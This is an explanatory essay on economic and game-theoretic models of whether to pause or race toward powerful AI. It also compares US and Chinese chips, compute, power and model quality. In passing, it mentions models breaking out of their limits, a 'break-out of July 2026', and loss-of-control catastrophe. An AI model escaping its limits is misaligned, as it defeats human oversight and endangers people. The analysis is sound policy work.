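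The surprising figures in the middle column follow from simple arithmetic. When γ is 2 and today's consumption is set at 1, wellbeing is now 6 and its ceiling is 7. Infinite consumption would therefore raise wellbeing by only a sixth, and ordinary growth would deliver part of that gain anyway. Jones thinks values of γ above 1 are more sensible, partly because a value of 1 or below implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption.

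Unlike the benefit of growth, the benefit of longer life doesn't shrink as people get richer. So the techno-optimist case against delay is much stronger when it rests on cures than when it rests on growth. Andreessen was right to talk about deaths, but that argument depends on AI delivering medicine and not just abundance.

Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk in Jones's model. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same. If AI doubles lifespans, the extra weight raises it from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives. This depends on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people feel otherwise, and that their view could justify more caution.

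A pause has no value in either model, because waiting never makes the AI safer. Jones says it may be best to delay until safety work has done what it can. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. In the corrected results, a pause is the best choice in some cases where the original results included no pause.

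### Waiting in order to learn

Delay can also be useful without making the technology safer, if people use the time to find out how dangerous it is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry decides when to switch to a faster-growing new technology. The technology may turn out to do great harm, and an industry that has switched may be unable to switch back.

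Their example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is on its way, arriving after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster lowers that chance, which by their formula falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Industries where the harm would be least should switch first. After a disaster, half of the industries that had switched would be unable to switch back, and their yearly damage would be one to five times what they produce.

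If the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, the last industry should switch to it after about 40 years; if it adds 1.8 points, after almost 60. The wait is longer for a better technology because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with its abilities. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit far in the future, where a short delay hardly affects it. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth favours faster adoption instead.

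Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too early, since they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until it has a good record. The economist Joshua Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. Liability is a serious alternative for harms such as fraud or faulty medical advice, but it wouldn't work for a disaster so large that nobody was left to sue.

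The 40- and 60-year figures do not show that AI must wait until the 2060s. Acemoglu and Lensman assume, for simplicity, that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not they use the technology. If people learn mostly by using it, delaying its use also slows the learning. The model is also about adoption, so it supports keeping AI out of power stations more directly than it supports a pause in training.

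### Whether faster growth could lower the risk

So far, speed has brought both benefits and danger. Before he wrote *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner worked with the economist Philip Trammell on an argument that faster growth could make extinction less likely. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives two reasons for this.

Faster progress shortens the time humanity spends at each level of technology, including the dangerous ones. If people could make lethal viruses but not yet stop them, and this brought a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, fifty years at that stage would add up to a risk of about 5%. If everything moved twice as fast, the stage would last 25 years and the risk would be about 2.5%.

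The second reason is that richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. Extra consumption means less to them, as in Jones's model, and they have more to lose. Risk may then rise as technology advances and later fall as people spend more on protection, and faster growth makes that fall come sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality followed a similar path.

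According to the newest abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the growth rate that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and "may easily be high". A society growing more slowly than that could have more consumption and less risk by speeding up. This is a strong argument against permanent stagnation, which leaves people living indefinitely with the dangers they already have.

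The argument is much weaker as a case for hurrying AI. The 2024 version is about an acceleration that affects all sectors alike, so vaccines and other protections speed up along with the dangers. Building larger AI models as fast as possible doesn't speed up all sectors alike, and it might lengthen the dangerous stage by starting it earlier without making the defences arrive sooner. This is close to Buterin's reason for wanting to speed up defence in particular.

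Rich societies also don't always spend their money on safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of the early work, one commenter points out that fear of conquest can make countries pay for dangerous weapons however rich they are. Aschenbrenner's first version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, from 2020, also allows that if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research yields less and less, humanity may be unable to avoid catastrophe however fast or slowly the economy grows.

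### The two numbers that decide the answer

Each of these calculations needs an estimate of the danger, and any case for or against a pause also needs an estimate of how much waiting reduces it. Nobody has measured either. Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". Acemoglu and Lensman took a median of about 10% from a survey of AI experts and doubled it to cover lesser disasters. Bostrom tries values from 1% to 99%, so a reader can find support in his tables for launching now or for waiting decades.

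Whether delay helps at all depends on where the danger comes from. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of having a powerful system around, which builds up every month, from the danger of each step to a stronger one. Slowing down gives safety researchers more time before each step, but it also means more months with the systems that already exist. If all the danger built up monthly, at a rate that didn't depend on a system's abilities, slowing down would increase the total.

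In Gan's main scenario, by contrast, the benefits of delay far outweigh the harm. AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Slowing research enough to add one month would cut that chance by about two percentage points. About 0.06% of the world's people die in a month, so if the catastrophe would kill everyone, the extra month would save more than 30 times as many lives as it lost, even if the AI would have ended all deaths. But the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the speed of safety learning to match another figure in the same example. He presents the numbers as a scenario, not an estimate.

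Researchers could make some progress on estimating the second number, for instance by tracking how much a year of safety work reduces the rate at which models break out of their limits. The first is harder to estimate because there are no past extinctions to count. A year's pause delays powerful AI by a year only if everyone observes it. If a rival keeps going, powerful AI may arrive almost as soon, from a developer who did none of the extra safety work.

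## Models of AI races

Whether China would keep going while the United States paused depends partly on what each country expects the other to do. Game theorists study choices of this kind, and people who make the race argument usually have the best-known example in mind, the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the argument as a table of outcomes, with higher numbers for better ones. With the two countries filled in, it looks like this:

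| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 3 for each | 0 for the United States, 4 for China |
| The United States races | 4 for the United States, 0 for China | 2 for each |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and China can reason the same way, so both countries race and get 2 when they could each have had 3 by holding back. Someone who accepts these payoffs can sincerely want a pause and still refuse to begin one.

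Only the order of the payoffs matters, and critics dispute that order. If racing is so dangerous that each country would prefer a joint pause to racing alone, each country's best choice is to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and the players' main problem is trust. If racing is more dangerous still, a country should hold back even when its rival doesn't.

All three situations can occur in a game that researchers use for experiments. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a version in which two companies choose in each round between safe work, which moves them forward one step, and unsafe work, which moves them one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race has a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. A company that did unsafe work may then lose everything it has won.

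*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives the average scores for companies that never switch between safe and unsafe work. Two safe companies get 59 points each. An unsafe company facing a safe one gets 121.6 if it escapes disaster, and its rival gets 5.4. Two unsafe companies get 68 each if they escape disaster. Unsafe work is therefore the better choice against either kind of rival when the chance of disaster is below about 51%, and safe work is better when the chance is above about 92%. Between those levels, a company does best by making the same choice as its rival.

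A company in this game risks only its own winnings. Most models of AI races instead treat the danger as shared, because the disaster that safety advocates fear would also hit the company's rival.

### Why a narrow lead leaves little room for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level, and if the AI fails, it causes a disaster for everyone.

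A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by making its own safety lower than the leader's by more than Δ. It will do that if the leader is too careful, so the most safety the leader can afford is

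safety = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. In that second race the runner-up could overtake by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, which would give it about a 20% chance of success. But losing is worth 0.2 to it as well, because the leader succeeds 40% of the time and the runner-up values that success at a half.

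This formula gives some support to the strategy of extending the American lead now and using it for safety later, because a longer lead makes the winner more careful. But halving the enmity between the two countries helps exactly as much as doubling the lead, so if the United States doubled its lead by measures that also doubled the enmity, the winner would be no safer than before.

The teams' knowledge also matters. The table below applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2.

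| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams are always safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a clear reason to cut corners. But knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking.

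Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous. The exception is a race in which capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

These results depend on each team choosing its safety level once. The teams cannot watch a rival and respond to what it does, or propose a deal.

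### When a worse disaster deters nobody

It seems obvious that two rivals would slow down if the disaster they risked were terrible enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they wouldn't. He compares what a country gets by launching a powerful AI with what it gets if its rival launches first:

launching first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

following: SπV − (1 − π)D

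V is the value of the AI, π is the chance that it is safe, S is the share of the value that goes to the follower, D is the cost of a disaster to each country, and I is the cost of the project. The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. When S is less than a half, launching first is better as soon as

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π]

and D appears nowhere in this condition.

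For example, suppose the project costs 1, the disaster costs 100, the chance of safety is 80%, and the follower gets nothing. Each country prefers to launch first once the AI is worth more than 1.25. But once the risk of disaster is counted, a launch has a positive expected payoff only if the AI is worth more than 26.25. Between those two values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", both countries rush to launch even though each expects a loss. If the disaster costs 1,000, the upper value rises to about 251 while the lower one stays at 1.25.

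Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't launch its missiles can expect peace to continue, so the harm from war is a reason only against attacking, and the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the deterrent. But holding back an AI doesn't protect a country if its rival launches one.

Concern about safety can make a country hurry. Suppose that in the same example a country believes its own AI would be safe 80% of the time and its rival's only 70%. Launching first lowers the risk by ten percentage points. That reduction is worth 10 to the country, which outweighs the cost of 1, so it should launch even if the AI has no other value. Both countries can believe that their own AI would be safer. Tan finds the same reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk.

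Tan suggests making developers liable for disasters or sharing the prize with the loser. In the example, the follower would have to receive about 49% of the value for the suicide region to disappear. Tan admits that damages would be hard to collect after a catastrophe, but he thinks the prospect of liability would deter reckless launches. He also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race. The slowdown proposals that followed the break-out of July 2026 cast some doubt on this prediction, but they don't show that the race has slowed.

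Tan's comparison between launching now and letting a rival launch now is weak because it leaves out the possibility that neither launches this year. In his own model, longer safety research makes AI safer, so a year in which both countries waited would be valuable. He takes the rival's acceleration as given because he is describing a race already under way, and he leaves the value of waiting to future research.

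### When a pause can hold

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two countries that each choose between racing to build superintelligence and a moratorium on it. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys, and that a country that pauses to work on safety can later build superintelligence without that risk. They set the benefit of winning safely at 1, and the harm from a catastrophe, C, can be larger than that.

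A simplified version of their game shows why it gives a different answer from Tan's. Let the countries be equally capable, let the winner take everything, and let a country that races always beat one that pauses. The average results for one country are then:

| Its choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| Race | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival races, racing is better by 0.425 whatever C is, because the risk of catastrophe is 15% either way. This is Tan's result. If the rival pauses, pausing is better once C exceeds about 2.3, meaning that losing control of AI would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Above that threshold, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable.

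The models disagree mainly because they rest on different assumptions about the rival. If China will race whatever the United States does, even a very high estimate of the danger gives Washington little reason to stop, but a high enough estimate is a strong reason to stop if China would do the same. A politician who says that the race makes the danger irrelevant is therefore assuming that China would race regardless, and a later section compares that assumption with the evidence.

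In Roussel and colleagues' full game, a country that pauses can still win if it is far enough ahead. This allows two further outcomes. When a catastrophe would be extremely costly, both countries pause without needing to trust each other. When it would be somewhat less costly, the leader may pause while the country behind takes the chance to race. Pauses are easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when nobody is sure what it takes to build superintelligence, because neither country can then count on winning a race.

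Roussel and colleagues think that a stable moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly see a loss of control as harmful. They cite the 2023 letter and statement and several polls, including one in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. But the game depends on how two governments rank the outcomes, and open letters and opinion polls are weak evidence of that.

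### Racing and pacing over time

Real competitors can change speed and respond to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do this continuously. Safety research advances at a steady rate, g, which is slower than the fastest possible AI development. There is no danger while the most advanced AI stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster that ends both firms' profits may strike at any moment, and the risk generally grows as AI gets further ahead. In this model, pacing means developing AI exactly as fast as safety research allows.

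In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. The result depends on how dangerous racing would be, which they summarise as a single rate of disaster.

| Danger from racing | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two values | Either racing or pacing |
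| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

The lower value is the growth in profits that each firm gives up when both slow down. The higher value is the growth that one firm gives up by slowing down while the other races. If safety research moves at half speed, with α = 2 and β = 1, the two values are 0.5 and 1.

In the middle range both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can make that happen by slowing down alone. In one example with a danger of 0.9, a firm with a small lead has a rival that will race whatever happens. The leader gets 0.340 by slowing until the rival catches up and 0.345 by racing from the start, so it races, even though both firms would do better if they trusted each other. One way to sustain pacing is for each firm to threaten to race forever if the other ever stops pacing.

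Whether the leader paces itself also depends on how far behind safety research is at the start. If the gap is too large, the leader keeps racing even where pacing would otherwise be possible, because safety would take too long to catch up. An agreement that is possible this year may therefore be impossible after a few more years of racing. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, and impatience can make it harder.

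Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, even a small danger would be enough to make mutual pacing possible between intense rivals. When two countries care almost entirely about who is ahead, β is nearly as large as α, so joint progress is worth little to either and the lower value falls close to zero. Racing would also remain possible, so the result would depend on whether the countries could trust or watch each other.

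This model strengthens the case for pacing considerably by assuming that safety research advances at the same rate however slowly AI develops. Many people who favour speed argue that researchers need advanced AI systems, both to study and to use as assistants. If they are right, slowing AI also slows safety research, and pacing helps less than the model implies.

### Races between companies in one country

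American laboratories would have reasons to race each other even if China had no AI industry. Gan assumes that three of them are racing and calculates what changes when they stop. He uses the same 18-month scenario as before, in which racing laboratories spend half their compute on making AI more capable.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
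| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but arriving early wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule binds all three, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Racing laboratories go faster than the rule would allow for two reasons. First, each of the three laboratories counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, because the other two bear the rest. Second, each hopes to win the market from the others, and in this scenario a year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this contest, since one of them will win the market however fast they all go.

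If one laboratory alone slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of compute they devote to capability from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that the rule would achieve. This result counts against both the hope that one responsible company can set the pace by example and the claim that restraint by a single company is useless.

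Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to internal controls and outside audits but not to any limit on speed. He concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much by getting ahead. Audits might push companies to do more safety work. In the model, if every laboratory raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. It wouldn't fall further because the laboratories would also raise the share used for capability from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

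Complete openness would work as well as the rule. If every laboratory published every discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow down out of self-interest. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings secret. Their discoveries also reach foreign competitors, whom Gan leaves out of the model.

These figures don't measure the real strength of competition, because Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend 50% and then chose the strength of competition that would produce that spending. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule still reduces the danger to about 4%, but competition for the market explains less than half of the difference on average. A rule that binds three American companies also leaves China free to continue, so it doesn't answer the race argument by itself.

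### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the table at the start of this section. They think that people who accept it assume that developers can build AGI soon, that AGI will give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who gets this advantage, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. They first argue that a race would be a mistake even if all four assumptions are true.

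Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman had similarly argued in "The Manhattan Trap" (2024) that a race for dominance makes both war and a loss of control more likely. They add that even if a country wins and keeps control of its AI, a few people in its government or companies may hold enough power to end democracy at home. They conclude that the countries face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each would be safer in a mutual pause than in a race it was winning.

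Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add slower dangers, such as a series of disruptions that wears institutions down until they collapse, or a gradual, unintended transfer of decisions to machines. They argue that someone who dismisses one of these dangers has little reason to dismiss the others, since each depends on different assumptions. This is a fair point about the total risk, but it is less clear that racing makes each danger much worse, because people could also hand their decisions over to machines slowly.

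People who favour racing usually reply that developers can control the technology, and that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down near the end. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. They deny that China is such an opponent and, like Tegmark, think an American push would make a Chinese push more likely.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how an AI race could lead to war through what political scientists call a security dilemma. A country arms itself because it is afraid, its rival sees this as a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. AI may make the problem worse because governments can't count it as they count aircraft or missiles. Two governments could look at the same facts and go to war because each concluded that it would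 win.

They also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence. If he is right, the loser of an AI race could still deter an attack and would have time to catch up, which would remove most of the reason for racing. But a country that wrongly believed it was about to lose its deterrent might still be quick to use its nuclear weapons.

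### Sabotage as a deterrent

In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to hold rivals back without trusting them. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country bids for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by spying, go on to cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. The three think that countries are already in this position, since large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend.

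In prisoner's dilemma terms, sabotage lowers the reward for racing alone. If that reward falls from 4 to below 3, the reward for mutual restraint, a country does better by holding back as long as its rival does too. This reduces the danger of a surprise sprint to dominance, even if neither government believes the other's promises.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has several weaknesses. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but governments could disagree for months about whether a large training run is a bid for dominance or just the next commercial model. A country might also miss a rival's decisive advance if it came from better algorithms rather than a larger data centre. Sabotage usually delays a project without ending it, so a country would have to keep attacking. If each side expects the other to strike its data centres before some critical moment, each has a reason to strike early.

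Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that countries make clear which actions would bring which response, and that they build data centres far from cities so that an attack kills fewer people. These measures would make the threat less dangerous, but they don't solve the problem of recognising a breach.

### What an agreement has to verify

A country can't respond to cheating it hasn't noticed, whether it relies on a treaty, a threat or a habit of cooperation. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a moratorium could be in both countries' interest and still fail because neither could verify that the other was complying.

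Fudenberg and Koh calculate how quickly a firm must notice that its rival is racing. They assume that each firm can hide a new model for a fixed time before releasing it. A firm that races secretly during that time builds a lead its rival can't undo. Pacing fails however short the delay is if racing is only slightly dangerous, can survive any delay if racing is very dangerous, and in between survives only if the delay is short enough. With the profit rates from their earlier example and a constant rate of disaster, their formula allows a delay about three times as long when the danger is 0.9 as when it is 0.7. Inspectors therefore have more time to detect racing when both sides believe the danger is serious.

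Inspectors also have more time to catch cheating if its benefits come slowly. Monthly inspections would probably catch a country that needed a year of secret work to gain a decisive lead, but they might miss one that could gain it in three weeks using AI that improves itself. This is a reason to set up inspections before AI can do most of its own research.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on tracking chips. But as algorithms improve, a limit on compute has to get stricter to have the same effect. Inspectors who check only chips may also miss models that a company has built and keeps for its own use. Fudenberg and Koh suggest putting outside evaluators inside the companies, where they could report on progress before a company releases a model.

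Countries may resist inspection because an inspector who can see enough to confirm compliance may also see secrets worth stealing. If the inspector reveals how close a country is to overtaking its rival, that could also make the race more dangerous, since this knowledge leads teams to cut corners in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that openness helps, because the firms in their model can respond to what they learn. An agreement could get much of the benefit with less of the risk if inspectors reported only whether each country had stayed within its limits, and not how capable its best AI model was.

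## Measurements of chips, power and the US–China gap

Nobody inspects AI developers in that way yet, so governments have to rely on outsiders' estimates to judge how close the race is. By those estimates, the United States has between five and fifty times as much AI compute as China, depending on what the analyst counts, but the best Chinese models are only about seven months behind the best American ones.

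### Who has the compute

Chips differ too much in speed to be compared by number alone, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision kind that suits AI, by that of an H100. This measure ignores memory, the links between chips and software quality, so it tends to overstate how well Chinese chips perform.

Epoch AI, a research group, tracks chips through customs records and adds an estimate of China's own production. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share rose from 60 to 63% a year between 2022 and 2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's figures. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they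 were less powerful.

Customs records are a poor guide to smuggled chips. Using evidence such as court cases and press reports, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute China had. Trade statistics point to Malaysia as one possible route. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

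Another method is to list the known large clusters and add up their performance. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues did this in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and found about 75% of the total in the United States and 15% in China in March 2025. China's share seemed to reach 40% at the start of 2022, but they can't tell whether that was real or came from gaps in their list. They also note that a cluster's location doesn't determine who uses it. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charts clusters from Epoch's data, treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little.

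ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, counting shipments, smuggling, domestic production and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China would have access to roughly 16% of it.

A second ChinaTalk analyst made an independent estimate based on demand, and found that China's chatbots, video generators, surveillance and other applications need the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. The analyst divided this by 55%, because working chips are often idle, and added 128,000 for training, which gives about 558,000. The analyst then assumed that only a fifth of China's chips are running at any moment, which implies a total stock of 2.8 million.

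The two totals are very close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk's range of 10 to 30% for the share of the stock in use would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

An official Chinese count is similar. The Bulgarian newspaper report *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (24 Chasa) puts it at 2,592 exaflops of AI compute in September 2026, up 146% in a year. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. The count would equal about 2.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or half as many if it refers to 8-bit.

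### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. In H100-equivalents, that is 880,000 compared with 23 million, or less than 4% of Nvidia's total.

Epoch reached the Huawei figure by estimating how many chips each source of memory could supply. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory cells that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly, and China makes little of it. Half of Huawei's chips this year will use a slower substitute, 430,000 will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and 80,000 will use newly smuggled memory. The remaining 240,000, or 16% of the total, will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Epoch calls this mix uncertain, but the total matches what the Wall Street Journal reported about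 Huawei's plans.

The chips are also weaker. Huawei's most powerful one has about half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Huawei chip in 4-bit arithmetic. If the Huawei chip costs $20,000 and the B300 $40,000, as Epoch assumes, the B300's advantage shrinks to 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

That is fairly close to Aschenbrenner's 2024 estimate of two to three times. He was right that China could make up for inefficient chips by spending more, but it can't buy memory that its own factories don't make and foreign factories aren't allowed to sell it.

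Export restrictions keep the most advanced chip-making machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. As a result, SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, fits 224 million. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its total output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

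Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, is more hopeful. He told investors that Chinese chips are only two years behind and that the only real problem is making enough of them, according to UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese news report. He expects the shortage to last through 2028 and to ease considerably within about five years. Chinese chipmakers plan to increase production of advanced wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) from about 30,000 a month to more than 500,000 by 2030. Such plans often slip, and more wafers don't help without memory chips to go with them.

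Analysts can check some of this with satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses them to judge which buildings were running at a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, based on spinning cooling fans, water vapour and parked cars. Epoch estimates the site's computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents and its power at 170 megawatts. The computing capacity is 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest AI data centre in the world. The images don't show the chips, so the compute figure depends on assumptions about what Huawei installed.

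### Money and electricity

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American technology companies will invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly for AI, against $102 billion for four Chinese ones. A late 2025 forecast in Semafor's *Why Jensen Huang was right to warn about China's AI capabilities* was about $490 billion and $70 billion. The forecast rose by about half in a few months, so such figures go out of date quickly, but the ratio stayed near seven to one.

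Private investment in AI companies was more lopsided in 2025, at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap* cautions that Chinese state funds complicate the comparison, because they provide some of the capital that private investors provide in America. The ratio of 23 to one therefore exaggerates the difference in money available.

China is strongest in electricity. Its generating capacity grew by about 430 gigawatts in 2024, according to official statistics, while American developers added a little under 50. Most of the Chinese growth was in solar and wind, which on average produce well below their nominal capacity, but the difference is still very large. The International Energy Agency's figures for that year imply that data centres used about 4% of American electricity and 1% of China's.

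Both countries have trouble getting power to where it is needed. In the United States, a typical new power plant has recently taken about five years to go from requesting a grid connection to producing power commercially, and some data centres face local opposition. China's sunniest and windiest areas are far from its coastal cities, and grid operators sometimes switch off plants whose power the lines can't carry. Beijing has encouraged companies to build data centres inland for this reason, and Horinger is in one of the regions it chose.

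Cheap power doesn't help much without chips to use it. At Horinger's rate of about two kilowatts per H100-equivalent, Huawei's 2026 output would need less than two gigawatts, and China added that much nominal capacity every two days in 2024. Nvidia's output for the year needs about 12 gigawatts, most of it in the United States, at very roughly two kilowatts per chip with its server. So electricity constrains American developers but hardly affects Chinese developers, who run out of chips first.

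AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that America can find enough power for 2027 and 2028, but that China will be in a strong position if the decisive advances come in the 2030s. By then, China might have enough chips to use its power capacity.

### The gap between the best models

People most often quote a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford HAI. The figure is based on scores from Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a score similar to a chess rating. In March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the lower score.

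That percentage has almost no meaning, because Arena scores have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing which model wins. A 39-point gap means that voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time, excluding ties. Visitors ask many everyday questions that all good models answer well, so the gap could be much larger in hard research or hacking.

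Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models took to match each level reached by American models. It finds that the lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months.

Other estimates measure how far open-weight models lag behind private ones, regardless of country. On Epoch AI's index, that lag has averaged four months since January 2026. NDTV reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a lag of four to seven months in cyber tasks, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so these figures suggest that China is catching up. But they measure something different from Epoch's seven-month figure, so subtracting one from the other would not give a rate of progress.

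The gap between American and Chinese models in test points can change while the lag in months stays the same. Suppose American models gain 12 points a year on some test and the best Chinese model is six points behind, a lag of six months. If progress doubles to 24 points a year in both countries and the lag stays at six months, the score gap grows to 12 points. On an easy test, the scores converge because both models get nearly everything right, even though the Chinese model remains months behind on harder work.

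A lag measured in months is more useful for deciding whether America has time to wait. It also matters to defenders. The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* explains that a lead in cyber skills gives governments and companies time to fix their software before powerful hacking tools become widespread.

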